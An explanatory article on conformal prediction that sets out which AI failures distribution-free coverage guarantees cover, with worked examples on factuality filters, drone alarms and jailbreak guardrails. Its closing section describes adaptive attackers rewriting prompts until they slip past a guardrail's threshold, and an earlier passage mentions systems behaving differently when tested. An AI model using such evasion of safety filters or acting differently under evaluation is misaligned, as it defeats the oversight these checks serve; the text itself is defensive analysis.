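# Which AI failures distribution-free coverage guarantees can and cannot address

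## What a coverage guarantee promises

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a predictive model's single answer with a set of answers, such as three candidate diagnoses or a range of doses. A theorem guarantees that the set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, where α is an error level the user chooses. At α = 0.1, the set misses the correct answer at most one time in ten. This is called a coverage guarantee, and it holds for any amount of data and any predictive model, including a neural network whose workings nobody can analyse.

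In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) trace conformal prediction to a 1998 paper by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik and a 1999 paper by Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer gathered the theory in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Researchers now apply the method to practical problems such as radiotherapy planning, as in *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026).

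The theorem's one condition is that future cases must resemble the test cases in a precise sense called exchangeability. AI failures can satisfy or violate this condition. When they violate it, the theorem guarantees no coverage rate, even if the software still reports one.

### Exchangeability

Cases are exchangeable when shuffling their order doesn't change their joint distribution, which is the probability of every possible combination of values. In symbols, (Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)) for every reordering σ. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable.

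Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck depend on one another, since dealing an ace makes another ace less likely, but every order of the same cards has the same probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a classical example, George Pólya's urn, in which drawing a colour makes that colour more likely on later draws. The urn starts with one red and one blue marble, and each marble drawn at random is replaced with two of the same colour. The sequence of draws is still exchangeable. For example, red then blue has probability 1/2 × 1/3, and so does blue then red.

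Daily temperatures from January to June are not exchangeable, because shuffling them destroys the upward trend. The questions a chatbot receives before and after someone publishes a way to bypass its safety training are not exchangeable either.

The proof of the guarantee uses exchangeability in a slightly different form. If we have n + 1 cases in no particular order, and one of them is the new case the system will meet next, each is equally likely to be the new one. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) describes the new case as having "no special status amongst the calibration data".

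### The procedure

The version in common use is split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. It needs a trained model and a calibration set of n labelled cases that the developer held back from training. It also needs a score that measures how badly a candidate answer fits an input.

1. Train the model on other data and fix the score function s(x, y), where x is an input and y a candidate answer.
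2. Compute the score of every calibration case, using its correct answer.
3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest. Take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up to a whole number.
4. For a new input, go through the candidate answers and keep each one whose score is at or below the threshold.

For a model that predicts a number, the usual score is the distance between the prediction and the candidate answer. If the model predicts a dose of 50 units and calibration has set the threshold at 2, the set is the interval from 48 to 52. For a classifier, one common score is the negative of the model's estimated probability for a label, so unlikely labels score high. The set then contains every label whose estimated probability meets a cut-off.

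The calibration cases have to be ones the model wasn't trained on. A model tends to make smaller errors on its training cases than on new ones, so a threshold based on its training errors would be too low.

The guarantee is valid for any score function, but a poor one produces larger sets, which can grow until they contain every possible answer. Coverage by itself is a very weak achievement. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues describes a degenerate procedure that ignores the input, returns the set of all possible answers with probability 1 − α, and returns the empty set otherwise. This procedure has exactly the required coverage but is useless. Anyone who reports a coverage figure should therefore also report the typical size of the sets.

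Very small calibration sets also make the guarantee uninformative. With α = 0.1 and eight calibration cases, k is 9, but there are only eight scores, so the method has no threshold and must return every possible answer. At that error level, it needs at least nine calibration cases to avoid this.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof is a counting argument. We first assume that no two scores are equal. We then add one more score to the n calibration scores, the score of the new input paired with its correct answer. Nobody can compute this score at the time because the correct answer is unknown, but it exists, so the proof can refer to it.

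The same fixed function turns each of the n + 1 cases into a score, so if the cases are exchangeable, the scores are too. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to n + 1 (largest). The chance that it is among the k smallest is k/(n + 1).

Now compare it with the threshold, which is the k-th smallest calibration score. The new score falls below the threshold exactly when at most k − 1 calibration scores are smaller than it, and that is the same as ranking k-th or lower among all n + 1. Since the correct answer enters the set exactly when its score does not exceed the threshold,

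P(the set contains the correct answer) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The last step holds because k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives essentially this argument but does not discuss ties. The lower bound still holds when several cases share a score, because ties can only raise the chance of landing at or below the k-th smallest score. The equality above then becomes "at least".

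With n = 999 and α = 0.1, (1 − α)(n + 1) is 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest calibration score. If no scores tie, coverage is exactly 900/1000, or 0.900. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage without ties is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), which is 0.901 here. The extra 0.001 allows for rounding (1 − α)(n + 1) up to a whole number, which this example doesn't need. The method is therefore hardly conservative, since a user who asks for 90% coverage gets 90%, and gets more only if scores tie often.

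The "+ 1" makes little difference at this size, but it matters a good deal when n is small. Without it, the threshold for 90% coverage with ten calibration cases would be the ninth smallest score. By the ranking argument, a new case would fall at or below that score with probability 9/11, about 82%. With the "+ 1", the threshold is the tenth smallest score, and the probability rises to 10/11, about 91%.

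The guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is averaged over every input the system might receive and every calibration set the developer might have drawn. Coverage can therefore be poor for particular groups even when the guarantee holds.

### What "distribution-free" covers

Statisticians call the method distribution-free because the theorem assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. The data may follow a bell curve, have heavy tails or fall into clumps. The theorem also doesn't require the model to be approximately right or the sample to be large. Most other methods for putting error bars on predictions assume at least that the distribution is smooth.

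A distribution-free guarantee holds for any data distribution, provided that calibration cases and future cases share it. The guarantee therefore does not cover a change from one distribution to another. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Stanton, Liu and colleagues write the standard requirement as an equation in which the calibration distribution equals the test distribution. The first item on their list of data that violate it is "data collected by AI agents".

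Stanton and colleagues prove that a version of the guarantee exists without exchangeability, provided that each case carries the right weight. That weight is the probability that this case, out of all of them, is the one in the new position. Under exchangeability all the weights are equal, so nobody has to work them out. Without it, someone must know or estimate how the data came about, including how the system's own earlier choices shaped what it saw next. The theorem is sound, but for many AI failures this knowledge is missing.

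The requirement does not apply to the model's training data. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), which develops a closely related method, states that the training data may come from a different distribution, as long as the calibration and test data share the same one. A developer can therefore take a language model trained on the open internet, calibrate it on a few thousand hospital queries, and have a valid guarantee for further queries from the same hospital.

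A careless user can break the condition by reusing calibration data, even if nothing in the world changes. Suppose a developer measures the error of two models on the calibration set, picks the better one and then computes its threshold from the same set. Coverage is no longer guaranteed, and Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers to explain why as an exercise. The developer used the calibration cases, but not the new case, to choose the model, so the new case is no longer interchangeable with them. Repeatedly tuning an AI system against one fixed test set causes the same problem.

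The method is also a hypothesis test. For each candidate answer, the hypothesis is that the new input, paired with that answer, belongs with the calibration cases. The p-value is the share of the n + 1 scores that are at least as large as the candidate's own, and the conformal set contains exactly the answers whose p-value exceeds α. An answer can have a low p-value because it is wrong or because conditions have changed since calibration, and the test cannot distinguish these two explanations.

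### Bounding a loss instead of a miss rate

Coverage treats every miss alike. That works for a diagnosis, which is either on the list or not, but it works badly for many other tasks. For example, a program that outlines tumours in a scan should not count as having failed because it left out one pixel. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to bound the expected value of a loss, which can be any number that measures how bad an output is, as long as it has a known maximum B.

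The system needs a dial, λ, that makes its output more cautious as it rises, for instance by marking more pixels as possible tumour. The loss on each case must never increase as λ goes up, and at the most cautious setting it must not exceed α. The developer computes the average loss on the n calibration cases at each setting and picks the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) · (average loss) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

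If no setting qualifies, the developer uses the most cautious one. Under exchangeability, the expected loss on the new case is at most α.

The left-hand side is the average loss over n + 1 cases if the new case has the largest possible loss, B. The new case's actual loss is at most B, so at the developer's chosen λ the true average over all n + 1 cases is also at most α. Now suppose someone could see the new case and picked the smallest λ that kept this true average within α. Their λ would be no larger than the developer's. It depends on the n + 1 cases but not on their order, so by exchangeability the expected loss on the new case at that λ equals the average over all n + 1 cases, which is at most α. The loss never rises as λ increases, so the expected loss at the developer's λ is also at most α.

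Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. With n = 999 and α = 0.1, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/1000 ≤ 0.1. This allows at most 99 misses, so the threshold is the 900th score, as before.

In their test on images of gut polyps, Angelopoulos and colleagues tried to bound the fraction of polyp pixels that the program missed. They calibrated on 1,000 images with α = 0.1, checked the result on the remaining 781, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data. With these settings, the average loss on the calibration images must be at most 0.0991. The average loss on the held-out images was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114 between splits. This closely matches the theory, but random splits of one pool of images are exchangeable by construction, so the experiment confirms the mathematics without showing how the program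 would perform at another hospital.

One feature of the condition that matters for AI safety is its dependence on B, the largest possible loss, which must be finite and stated in advance. With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the condition cannot be met if B exceeds about 100, even if every calibration case went perfectly, because B/(n + 1) alone is then greater than α.

The other requirement is that more caution never does more harm. A medical chatbot that refuses more questions gives less dangerous advice but also withholds more advice that someone needed, so its total loss may fall and then rise again. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct examples of such losses in which the plain procedure's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to B, the maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) reviews two repairs that they proposed. One replaces the loss at each setting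 with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This preserves the full guarantee but causes needless caution when the loss swings widely. The other applies the same smoothing only to the average loss and drops the B term, which gives a guarantee only in the limit of large samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) takes a more general approach. It splits the original proof in two and finds that the risk is bounded by stability, which means roughly that adding the new case to the calibration data would hardly change the outcome. A loss that falls steadily with caution is one way to get stability, but there are others.

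### An average over calibration sets, or confidence in one

Engineers who test AI systems often report a different number, an upper limit on the true failure rate at, say, 95% confidence, which they compute from the number of failures in n independent tests. The standard exact method dates from a 1934 paper by Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson. For m failures in n tests, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing m or fewer failures is 5%. At any higher failure rate, that probability would be even lower.

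Suppose 99 of 999 tests fail. The observed failure rate is 9.9%, and the 95% upper confidence limit is about 11.6%. Split conformal prediction with α = 0.1 also leaves 99 misses among 999 calibration cases, and its theorem gives a miss rate of 10%. Both figures are correct, but the 10% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, while the 11.6% is an upper limit for the one system in hand. Limits computed this way are high enough 95% of the time.

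A developer has only one calibration set, and its true coverage may differ from the average over many sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues work out how much coverage varies between sets. If the data are independent and the scores have no ties, the true coverage from one calibration set follows a Beta distribution. For n = 999 and α = 0.1, its mean is 0.900 and its standard deviation is a little under 0.01. About one calibration set in twenty gives a true miss rate above 11.6%. This figure matches the Clopper–Pearson limit because both calculations use the same Beta distribution.

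Someone who wants 95% confidence that this particular system's miss rate is below 10% has to set a stricter threshold. In the running example, the threshold must leave roughly 84 calibration misses instead of 99, which puts it near the 915th score. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* generalises this idea to other losses. The method computes an upper confidence limit on the expected loss at each setting of the dial, then chooses the least cautious setting where the limit is below α both there and at every more cautious setting. This seems the better form of guarantee for a safety claim about a deployed system, because it applies to that system rather than to an average over hypothetical calibration sets. However, it requires a stronger assumption than exchangeability, namely that the cases are independent draws from one distribution.

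### Average-case and worst-case bounds

Conformal guarantees and Clopper–Pearson limits are both average-case bounds. An average-case bound limits how often failure occurs when inputs come from a stated distribution. A worst-case bound holds for every input in a stated set, however someone chooses the input. If P is the distribution and S the set, the two have the forms

average case: P(failure on X) ≤ α, where X comes from P;

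worst case: no failure on x, for every x in S.

A content filter that faces 1,000 equally likely requests and fails on exactly one has a failure rate of 0.1%, well within an average-case bound of 1%. No worst-case bound holds over the same requests, and a person who knows which one gets through can make the same filter fail every time by choosing that request.

A worst-case bound over a set of inputs S implies an average-case bound for any distribution that stays inside S. The converse holds only in the trivial case where the failure probability is zero and every input in S has a nonzero probability. However, S must be small or simple enough for a worst-case bound to be provable for every input in it, and the bound doesn't cover inputs outside S.

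An average-case bound also applies to only one new case at a time. With α = 0.1 and independent data, the guaranteed minimum probability that ten prediction sets all contain their correct answers is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a large calibration set and no ties, the actual probability is close to this minimum.

The theorem covers random errors on inputs from a stable source. Other kinds of failure can break exchangeability between the calibration cases and the cases met in use. An attacker who has studied a defence need not choose inputs from the distribution that the calibration set sampled. A system that searches hard for high-scoring actions finds ones that random sampling would almost never have produced. A system that behaves differently when tested supplies calibration cases unlike its behaviour in use, even if the inputs look the same. A catastrophic failure, one so harmful that a single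 occurrence is unacceptable, may satisfy exchangeability, but a low average rate may still be the wrong thing to ask for.

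## Random errors, where the guarantee holds

Here, a random error is a mistake whose cause does not depend on the calibration set, the threshold or anyone's wish for the system to fail. It must also occur on a case that arrives in the same way as the calibration cases did. The theorem needs only this last condition, which makes a new case exchangeable with the calibration cases. The other conditions are reasons to expect cases to keep arriving in the same way once the system is in use and people can react to it.

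"Random" describes how the cases arrive, so a random error can still be predictable. Suppose a language model always gives the wrong birthplace for one composer. If questions about the composer make up the same share of traffic before and after calibration, the mistake counts toward the miss rate in proportion to how often it occurs, and the bound holds.

A classifier that returns a set of possible diagnoses for a chest X-ray may miss a small fracture because a shadow hides it. The shadow would be there whatever threshold the developer had set. The miss is a random error if next month's patients reach the hospital by the same route as the patients in the calibration set. Such misses can stop being random without anyone meaning harm. For example, radiologists may learn that the classifier handles ordinary scans well and start sending it only the puzzling ones, which are harder than the calibration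 cases. A new scanner could also make new scans differ from the calibration scans. And because radiologists supply the calibration labels, the guarantee applies to the diagnosis a radiologist would give, which may not be the disease the patient has.

A model that answers factual questions meets the definition if users keep asking the same mix of questions and the developer doesn't change the model or its sources. A model that chooses its own searches can also meet it, although data collected by AI agents are a standard example of non-exchangeable data. The cases can be exchangeable if each one is a whole question, with all its searches and the final answer, and the model carries nothing over from one question to the next. Its choices then affect what happens within a case but not which case comes next. The cases are no longer exchangeable if the agent remembers earlier questions or picks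 its next task based on earlier results.

A robot's warning system meets the definition when the robot starts from the same range of positions, follows the same control policy and encounters the same obstacles as in the recorded runs. If engineers then reprogram the robot to avoid the places where the alarm sounds, its remaining failures depend on the alarm's threshold and are no longer random errors in this sense.

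### Checking the bound on factual answers

In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced conformal factuality, which splits a model's response into single claims, scores each claim and deletes those with low scores. A high score is good here, the reverse of the usual convention. For each of n calibration questions, the developer finds the highest score that any unsupported claim received. The threshold is the k-th smallest of these n scores, with k chosen as in ordinary split conformal prediction, and the filter keeps only claims that score above it. A filtered response to a new question then contains an unsupported claim only if the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the original response exceeds the threshold. By the ranking argument, the probability of that is at most α.

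Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the filter on models that look up evidence in several rounds before answering. For each combination of two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini) and three question sets, they made 100 random splits of 60 questions into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. Without the filter, between 55.6% and 76.0% of responses had every claim supported. With the filter, that share was between 88.7% and 91.3% for a target of 90%, and between 95.8% and 97.2% for a target of 95%.

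These figures agree with the ranking argument. With 30 calibration cases, k is 28 for the 90% target and 30 for the 95% target, so if there are no ties, the expected rates are 28/31, or 90.3%, and 30/31, or 96.8%. As with the polyp images, random splits guarantee exchangeability, so the agreement mainly shows that the software works. The experiment is more informative about what is given up to reach this coverage, which no theorem gives in advance.

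At the 95% target, the filter kept only 4.4% to 31.1% of the claims, and only 9.7% to 51.4% of responses had any claims left. An empty response contains no unsupported claim, so it counts as a success. GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, had an overall success rate of 96.4%, but more than nine in ten of its responses were empty. Of the rest, only 71.7% were fully supported.

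Rehman and Yeh's *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, and with Llama 3.1 8B. This time the model decided whether to search again or stop. The table gives results at the 95% target, again with 30 calibration questions. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from the two before it, which are averages over 100 splits.

| Model and question set | Fully supported without filter | Responses not empty after filter | Fully supported among those | Fully supported or empty |
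|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81.4% | 36.5% | 95.2% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65.3% | 17.2% | 89.1% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85.3% | 51.2% | 95.6% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 70.9% | 38.7% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 64.8% | 21.0% | 91.5% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 66.8% | 60.2% | 94.6% | 97% |

The bound applies to the last column, the probability that the model answers and is wrong. A user who receives an answer cares about the column before it, the probability that the model is wrong given that it answered. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two and develops a method for bounding the second. They can differ greatly. If a system answers 20% of questions, a 5% bound on the first probability allows a quarter of its answers to be wrong.

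The small calibration sets cause some of the empty responses. With n = 30 and a 95% target, the threshold is the largest of the 30 numbers, so a single unsupported claim with a very high score can empty most later responses. The next target down, 92.5%, uses the second largest number and has an expected rate of 93.5%. At that target, GPT-6 Luna gave non-empty responses to 67.3% of the HotpotQA questions, compared with 36.5% at the 95% target. A larger calibration set would allow a rate close to 95%, with a share of non-empty responses somewhere between 36.5% and 67.3%.

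More data would not remove the problem, however. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with 601 requests for biographies, 1,050 mathematics problems and 1,000 search queries, and also found that high targets produced many empty responses. The filter can only delete claims, so its usefulness depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. Rehman and Yeh scored claims by how close they were in meaning to the retrieved passages, but a claim with one wrong date can be very close to a passage with the right one. Chen and colleagues had more success with small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim. These matched or beat large language models as scorers while using less than a hundredth of the computation.

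Chen and colleagues also tested the filter on data that differed from the calibration data. When they calibrated it on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to responses from other models, the share of fully factual responses could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and the drop was largest on the mathematics problems. In another test on biographies, they replaced a quarter of the true claims in the test responses with plausible false ones. The filter missed its target by a wide margin when the calibration data contained fewer of these false claims. When the calibration data contained the same share, the filter met its target despite the added errors, though many more responses came out empty.

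All of these results depend on who or what labels a claim as supported. In both of Rehman and Yeh's studies, the language model that wrote the answer also labelled its claims. If it misses a certain kind of falsehood when writing, it may miss it again when checking, and the guarantee then applies to the model's labels rather than to whether the claims are true. Chen and colleagues labelled claims with GPT-5-nano, which had also written the responses in some of their tests, but they compared its labels with human ones.

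### Checking the bound on a robot's alarm

In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), Feldman, Vincent and colleagues built a warning system for a small four-rotor drone. A person watches simulated flights and stops any that become unsafe, and the system records the drone's state, such as its position, tilt and speed, at that moment. Later, an alarm sounds whenever the drone's state comes within distance r of a recorded unsafe state. To set r, the researchers measure the distance from each of the N recorded states to its nearest neighbour among the others, and take the k-th smallest. Using the same N states both to define the danger zone and to calibrate it would normally invalidate the guarantee, but Feldman and colleagues prove that it remains valid for nearest-neighbour distances.

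The guarantee applies to whole flights, even though successive moments in one flight are far from independent. Every unsafe flight ends in an unsafe state, and that final state is exchangeable with the recorded ones. If no alarm sounded during the flight, none sounded at the final state, and the probability of that is at most α. The alarm may come only when a person would have stopped the flight, which could be too late to recover. People labelling the flights can allow for this by stopping them early.

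In one experiment the drone flew among obstacles its controller did not know about, and about half the flights crashed. The researchers fitted the warning system 20 times, each time with 25 new unsafe flights, and tested it on 500 flights. At every error level α from 1/26 to 25/26, the average share of flights that crashed without an alarm stayed within the bound. A second experiment used a drone that steered by camera towards a gate. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights and judged 45 unsafe. The researchers fitted the system on 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights and tested it on the rest, over 20 random splits, and again the average miss rate stayed below α.

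The drawback here is false alarms. Feldman and colleagues reduced them by also considering the distance to the nearest safe state. For the camera-guided drone, they compared several ways of compressing the images. The number of false alarms varied, but the miss rate stayed within the bound for all of them. The amount of data also limits the guarantee. With 25 unsafe flights, the smallest error level the method can enforce is 1/26, or 3.8%.

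The researchers also varied where the drone started, which changed the obstacles it tended to hit. With α = 0.05, a system fitted only on crashes from one side of the room missed more and more crashes as flights from the other side became common. When a quarter of the crashes used for fitting came from the other side, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mixture they tried. Any change in the mixture breaks exchangeability, but the effect here was small as long as the system was fitted on both kinds of crash.

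### How far one calibration set can stray

The achieved rates in these studies are averages over many calibration sets or splits, but a deployed system has only one calibration set. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, the system's true coverage follows a Beta distribution, which can be derived in a few steps.

Each calibration score has some share of all possible cases scoring at or below it. Whatever the distribution of scores, these n shares behave like independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, and the system's true coverage is the share of cases at or below that threshold. True coverage is therefore the k-th smallest of the n shares, so it follows the distribution Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

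With n = 999 calibration cases and α = 0.1, coverage follows a Beta(900, 100) distribution. It usually lies between 0.88 and 0.92, which is why *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) puts the probability of coverage in that range at about 96%.

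True coverage can stray much further from the target when the calibration set is small. With 30 cases and a 90% target, as in Rehman and Yeh's experiments, true coverage follows a Beta(28, 3) distribution, and about 4% of calibration sets give a true coverage below 80%. The guarantee still holds, because it is an average over calibration sets and others give more than 90%, but that does not help a developer who has drawn a bad one.

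Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculates that a developer needs 128 cases for a 95% probability that true coverage lies within 5 percentage points of a 90% target. A margin of 1 point requires 3,448 cases, and a margin of half a point requires 13,821. Halving the margin requires roughly four times as many cases, as is usual in sampling.

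### Misses that share a threshold

Every prediction in a deployment uses the same threshold. If the threshold happens to be too low, it is too low for all of them, so misses are correlated even when the cases are independent.

Marques gives the exact rule. Suppose a system has handled m new cases and missed j of them. Without ties, the probability that it misses the next one is

(n + 1 − k + j)/(n + 1 + m).

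Hits and misses on new cases follow Pólya's urn. With 999 calibration cases and a 90% target, the urn starts with 900 marbles for hits and 100 for misses. For each new case, a marble is drawn and returned with another of the same colour. The probability of a miss starts at 10%, and one miss raises it to 101/1001, or 10.09%. With 30 calibration cases and a 95% target, it starts at 1/31, or 3.2%, and one miss raises it to 2/32, or 6.3%.

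Even an increase from 10% to 10.09% greatly widens the spread in the number of misses over many cases. In 10,000 cases, the expected number of misses is 1,000. If misses were independent, the standard deviation would be 30. With a shared calibration set of 999 cases, it is about 99. An operator who plans for up to 1,060 misses, two standard deviations above the mean under independence, will see more than that far more often than expected.

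Cases may also be correlated, as when one patient has several scans or one traffic jam produces several near-collisions. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) discuss this in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, for a system that warns drivers of danger. Each dangerous situation can be exchangeable with the calibration data even if the situations depend on one another, so the bound holds for each one separately. That may satisfy an individual driver, who will rarely be in more than one collision, but a company with a large fleet has more reason to worry because many warnings could fail together. Luo and colleagues found that failures were not highly correlated in two sets of real driving data, but the guarantee does not rule out high correlation.

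### Groups that the average hides

Suppose the prediction sets always miss the correct answer for 5% of inputs and contain it 94.7% of the time for the rest. Overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.947, or about 90%, so the system meets its 90% target, and a larger calibration set would not reveal a problem with this overall figure. People whose inputs fall in the 5% get a wrong set every time, and an attacker who can identify that group can produce failures at will.

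*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and the ranges are right 95% of the time. That rate could hold even if the ranges were wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right often enough for older patients, whose accurate predictions don't help the younger ones.

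Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, applied split conformal prediction to a spam filter with 999 calibration messages and a target error rate of 5%. Over eight random splits, the average error rate was 5.75%, fairly close to the target, but it was 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam.

Language models show the same pattern. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for a factuality filter calibrated jointly on questions about inventions and questions about landmarks. The standard filter met its target on average but not within each category, while a version that adapted to the question came close to the target in both. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns more generally that easy prompts may get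 more coverage than they need and hard prompts too little. Average coverage is a poor summary if people most need reliable answers to the hard prompts.

A developer can look for such groups by measuring coverage in each group and reporting the lowest figure. *A Gentle Introduction* also suggests sorting test cases by the size of their prediction sets and measuring coverage for each size. This method doesn't require a list of groups, and it can expose a model that gives small prediction sets, which imply high confidence, for inputs it handles poorly.

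### Why exact conditional coverage is impossible

The ideal would be coverage of at least 1 − α for every individual input x:

P(the set contains the correct answer | the input is x) ≥ 1 − α.

No useful method can guarantee this for every possible data distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) traces this impossibility result to the 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman later proved a version for numerical predictions, and Vovk's 2012 paper extends it to classification.

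The theorem concerns inputs that each have probability zero, as when an input includes a continuous measurement such as exact blood pressure. If a method has conditional coverage of at least 1 − α under every distribution, then for almost every such input it does no better than a procedure that ignores the input. If the method predicts a number, its prediction set has infinite expected length. If it predicts a label, the set includes each possible label, even implausible ones, with probability at least 1 − α. With 1,000 labels and α = 0.1, the set contains at least 900 of them on average.

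The proof works because a finite calibration set cannot rule out a strange exception in a region that contains none of its cases. Suppose we draw a region around an input x, small enough that a new case falls inside with probability one in a million. The chance that any of 999 calibration cases falls inside is below 0.1%. Now suppose a second world is identical to the real one except that the correct answer inside this region is always some absurd label y. Calibration sets from the two worlds are almost always indistinguishable, so the method must behave almost identically in both.

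In the second world, the guarantee requires the method to include y at least 90% of the time for inputs in the region. The method must therefore include y at least 89.9% of the time in the real world, and shrinking the region brings this figure arbitrarily close to 90%. Since y could have been any label, the method must include every label about that often. For numerical predictions, the second world spreads the answers in the region over an enormous range, and no set of limited length can cover enough of it. A full proof must also keep the model's training data out of the region, which can be done by making the region small enough.

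The argument fails for inputs that recur. If a hospital's system receives only a few distinct inputs, each many times, the developer can calibrate on past cases with the same input. The theorem also does not strictly apply to text prompts, because they are discrete and each can have a positive probability. But most long prompts are so rare that a calibration set would almost never contain them, and for those the argument works nearly as well.

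Assumptions about the data can also make conditional coverage achievable in large samples. If the distribution of answers changes smoothly with the input, cases near an input x provide information about the answers at x, and some methods have conditional coverage that approaches the target as the sample grows. This guarantee is not distribution-free, and it is not exact for a finite sample.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a method could offer a weaker guarantee, with coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, without naming the groups beforehand. One crude solution is to run the ordinary method at the stricter error level αδ. Misses within a group cannot outnumber all misses, so they make up at most αδ of all cases, and dividing by the group's share gives a miss rate of at most α within the group. To protect every group of 5% or more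 at α = 0.1, the developer would need sets with 99.5% overall coverage, which may be very wide. They proved that, for continuous inputs, no method can do essentially better than this kind of crude solution.

### Separate calibration for named groups

Mondrian conformal prediction is a partial remedy when the developer can name the important groups in advance. The developer sorts the calibration cases into groups, computes a threshold for each group from its own cases, and applies that threshold to new cases from the same group. Shuffling the cases within a group does not change their joint distribution, so the ranking argument holds within each group, and every group has coverage of at least 1 − α.

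The groups can even depend on the correct answer, which is unknown when the system makes its prediction. The method compares a message with the calibration messages that were spam to decide whether "spam" belongs in the set, and with the legitimate ones to decide whether "legitimate" does. When Vovk calibrated the spam filter this way, average error rates became 5.10% for legitimate email and 5.15% for spam. The share of messages that received both labels rose only from 0.41% to 1.15%. Luo and colleagues use the same idea for their driver warnings, calibrating on dangerous situations alone so that the bound applies to the share of dangers the system misses. An alarm that never sounds could easily meet a bound on all driving, because most driving is safe.

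Calibrating each group separately leaves fewer cases per group. A group that makes up 5% of 999 calibration cases has about 50. With α = 0.1, the standard deviation of its true coverage is about 4 percentage points, compared with just under 1 point for the full set. Vovk advises against letting a typical group fall much below 100 cases. Reaching 100 for a group that makes up 1% of the population requires collecting about 10,000 cases or deliberately oversampling the group.

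The developer must also choose the groups without looking at the calibration scores. If they search the calibration set for the worst-served group and then calibrate that group on the same cases, the guarantee no longer holds for it. Picking a model on the calibration set loses the guarantee in the same way. The developer can avoid this by searching for the group in a separate set of labelled cases.

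Groups often overlap, since a patient can be under 25, diabetic and a smoker. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every sufficiently large group and use the most cautious one that applies to the patient. Their method gives reasonably narrow ranges when the collection of groups is simple relative to the amount of data. As the collection becomes more complex, the ranges widen until the method is no better than the crude solution. Patients with an unlisted rare implant still get only the average protection for the larger groups they belong to.

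## Attackers who choose their inputs

An attacker picks inputs to make the system fail. A coverage guarantee can still hold, because exchangeability does not depend on anyone's motives, and some attackers' inputs satisfy it.

Most of the evidence concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. A common defence is a guardrail, a separate filter that screens prompts or responses. Suppose a developer collects 999 jailbreak attempts and scores each one, giving higher scores to those that look less like attacks. With α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th smallest score, and the guardrail blocks anything that scores at or below it. Because the calibration set contains only attacks, the ranking argument limits the next attack's chance of getting through to at most 5%, provided that the attack is exchangeable with the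 999.

### Four kinds of attacker

Some attackers come from a stable population. If the 999 attempts and the next one are all random draws from the same people using the same methods, the ranking argument holds. The 5% bound then applies to the next attempt, even if the attackers are skilled and determined.

Other attackers use a type of attack that nobody had invented when the developer calibrated the guardrail. The new attempt differs systematically from the other 999, so it is no longer equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, and the proof fails. The new method may be easy to catch, but the theorem no longer gives a rate. If a tenth of all attacks used a new method that always worked, and the rest succeeded 5% of the time, the overall success rate would be 14.5%.

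An adaptive attacker chooses inputs after learning how the deployed defence responds. The new case then depends on the threshold, and therefore on the calibration scores. An attacker who can compute the score may rewrite a prompt until it scores above the threshold. Its rank is then always above 950 rather than random.

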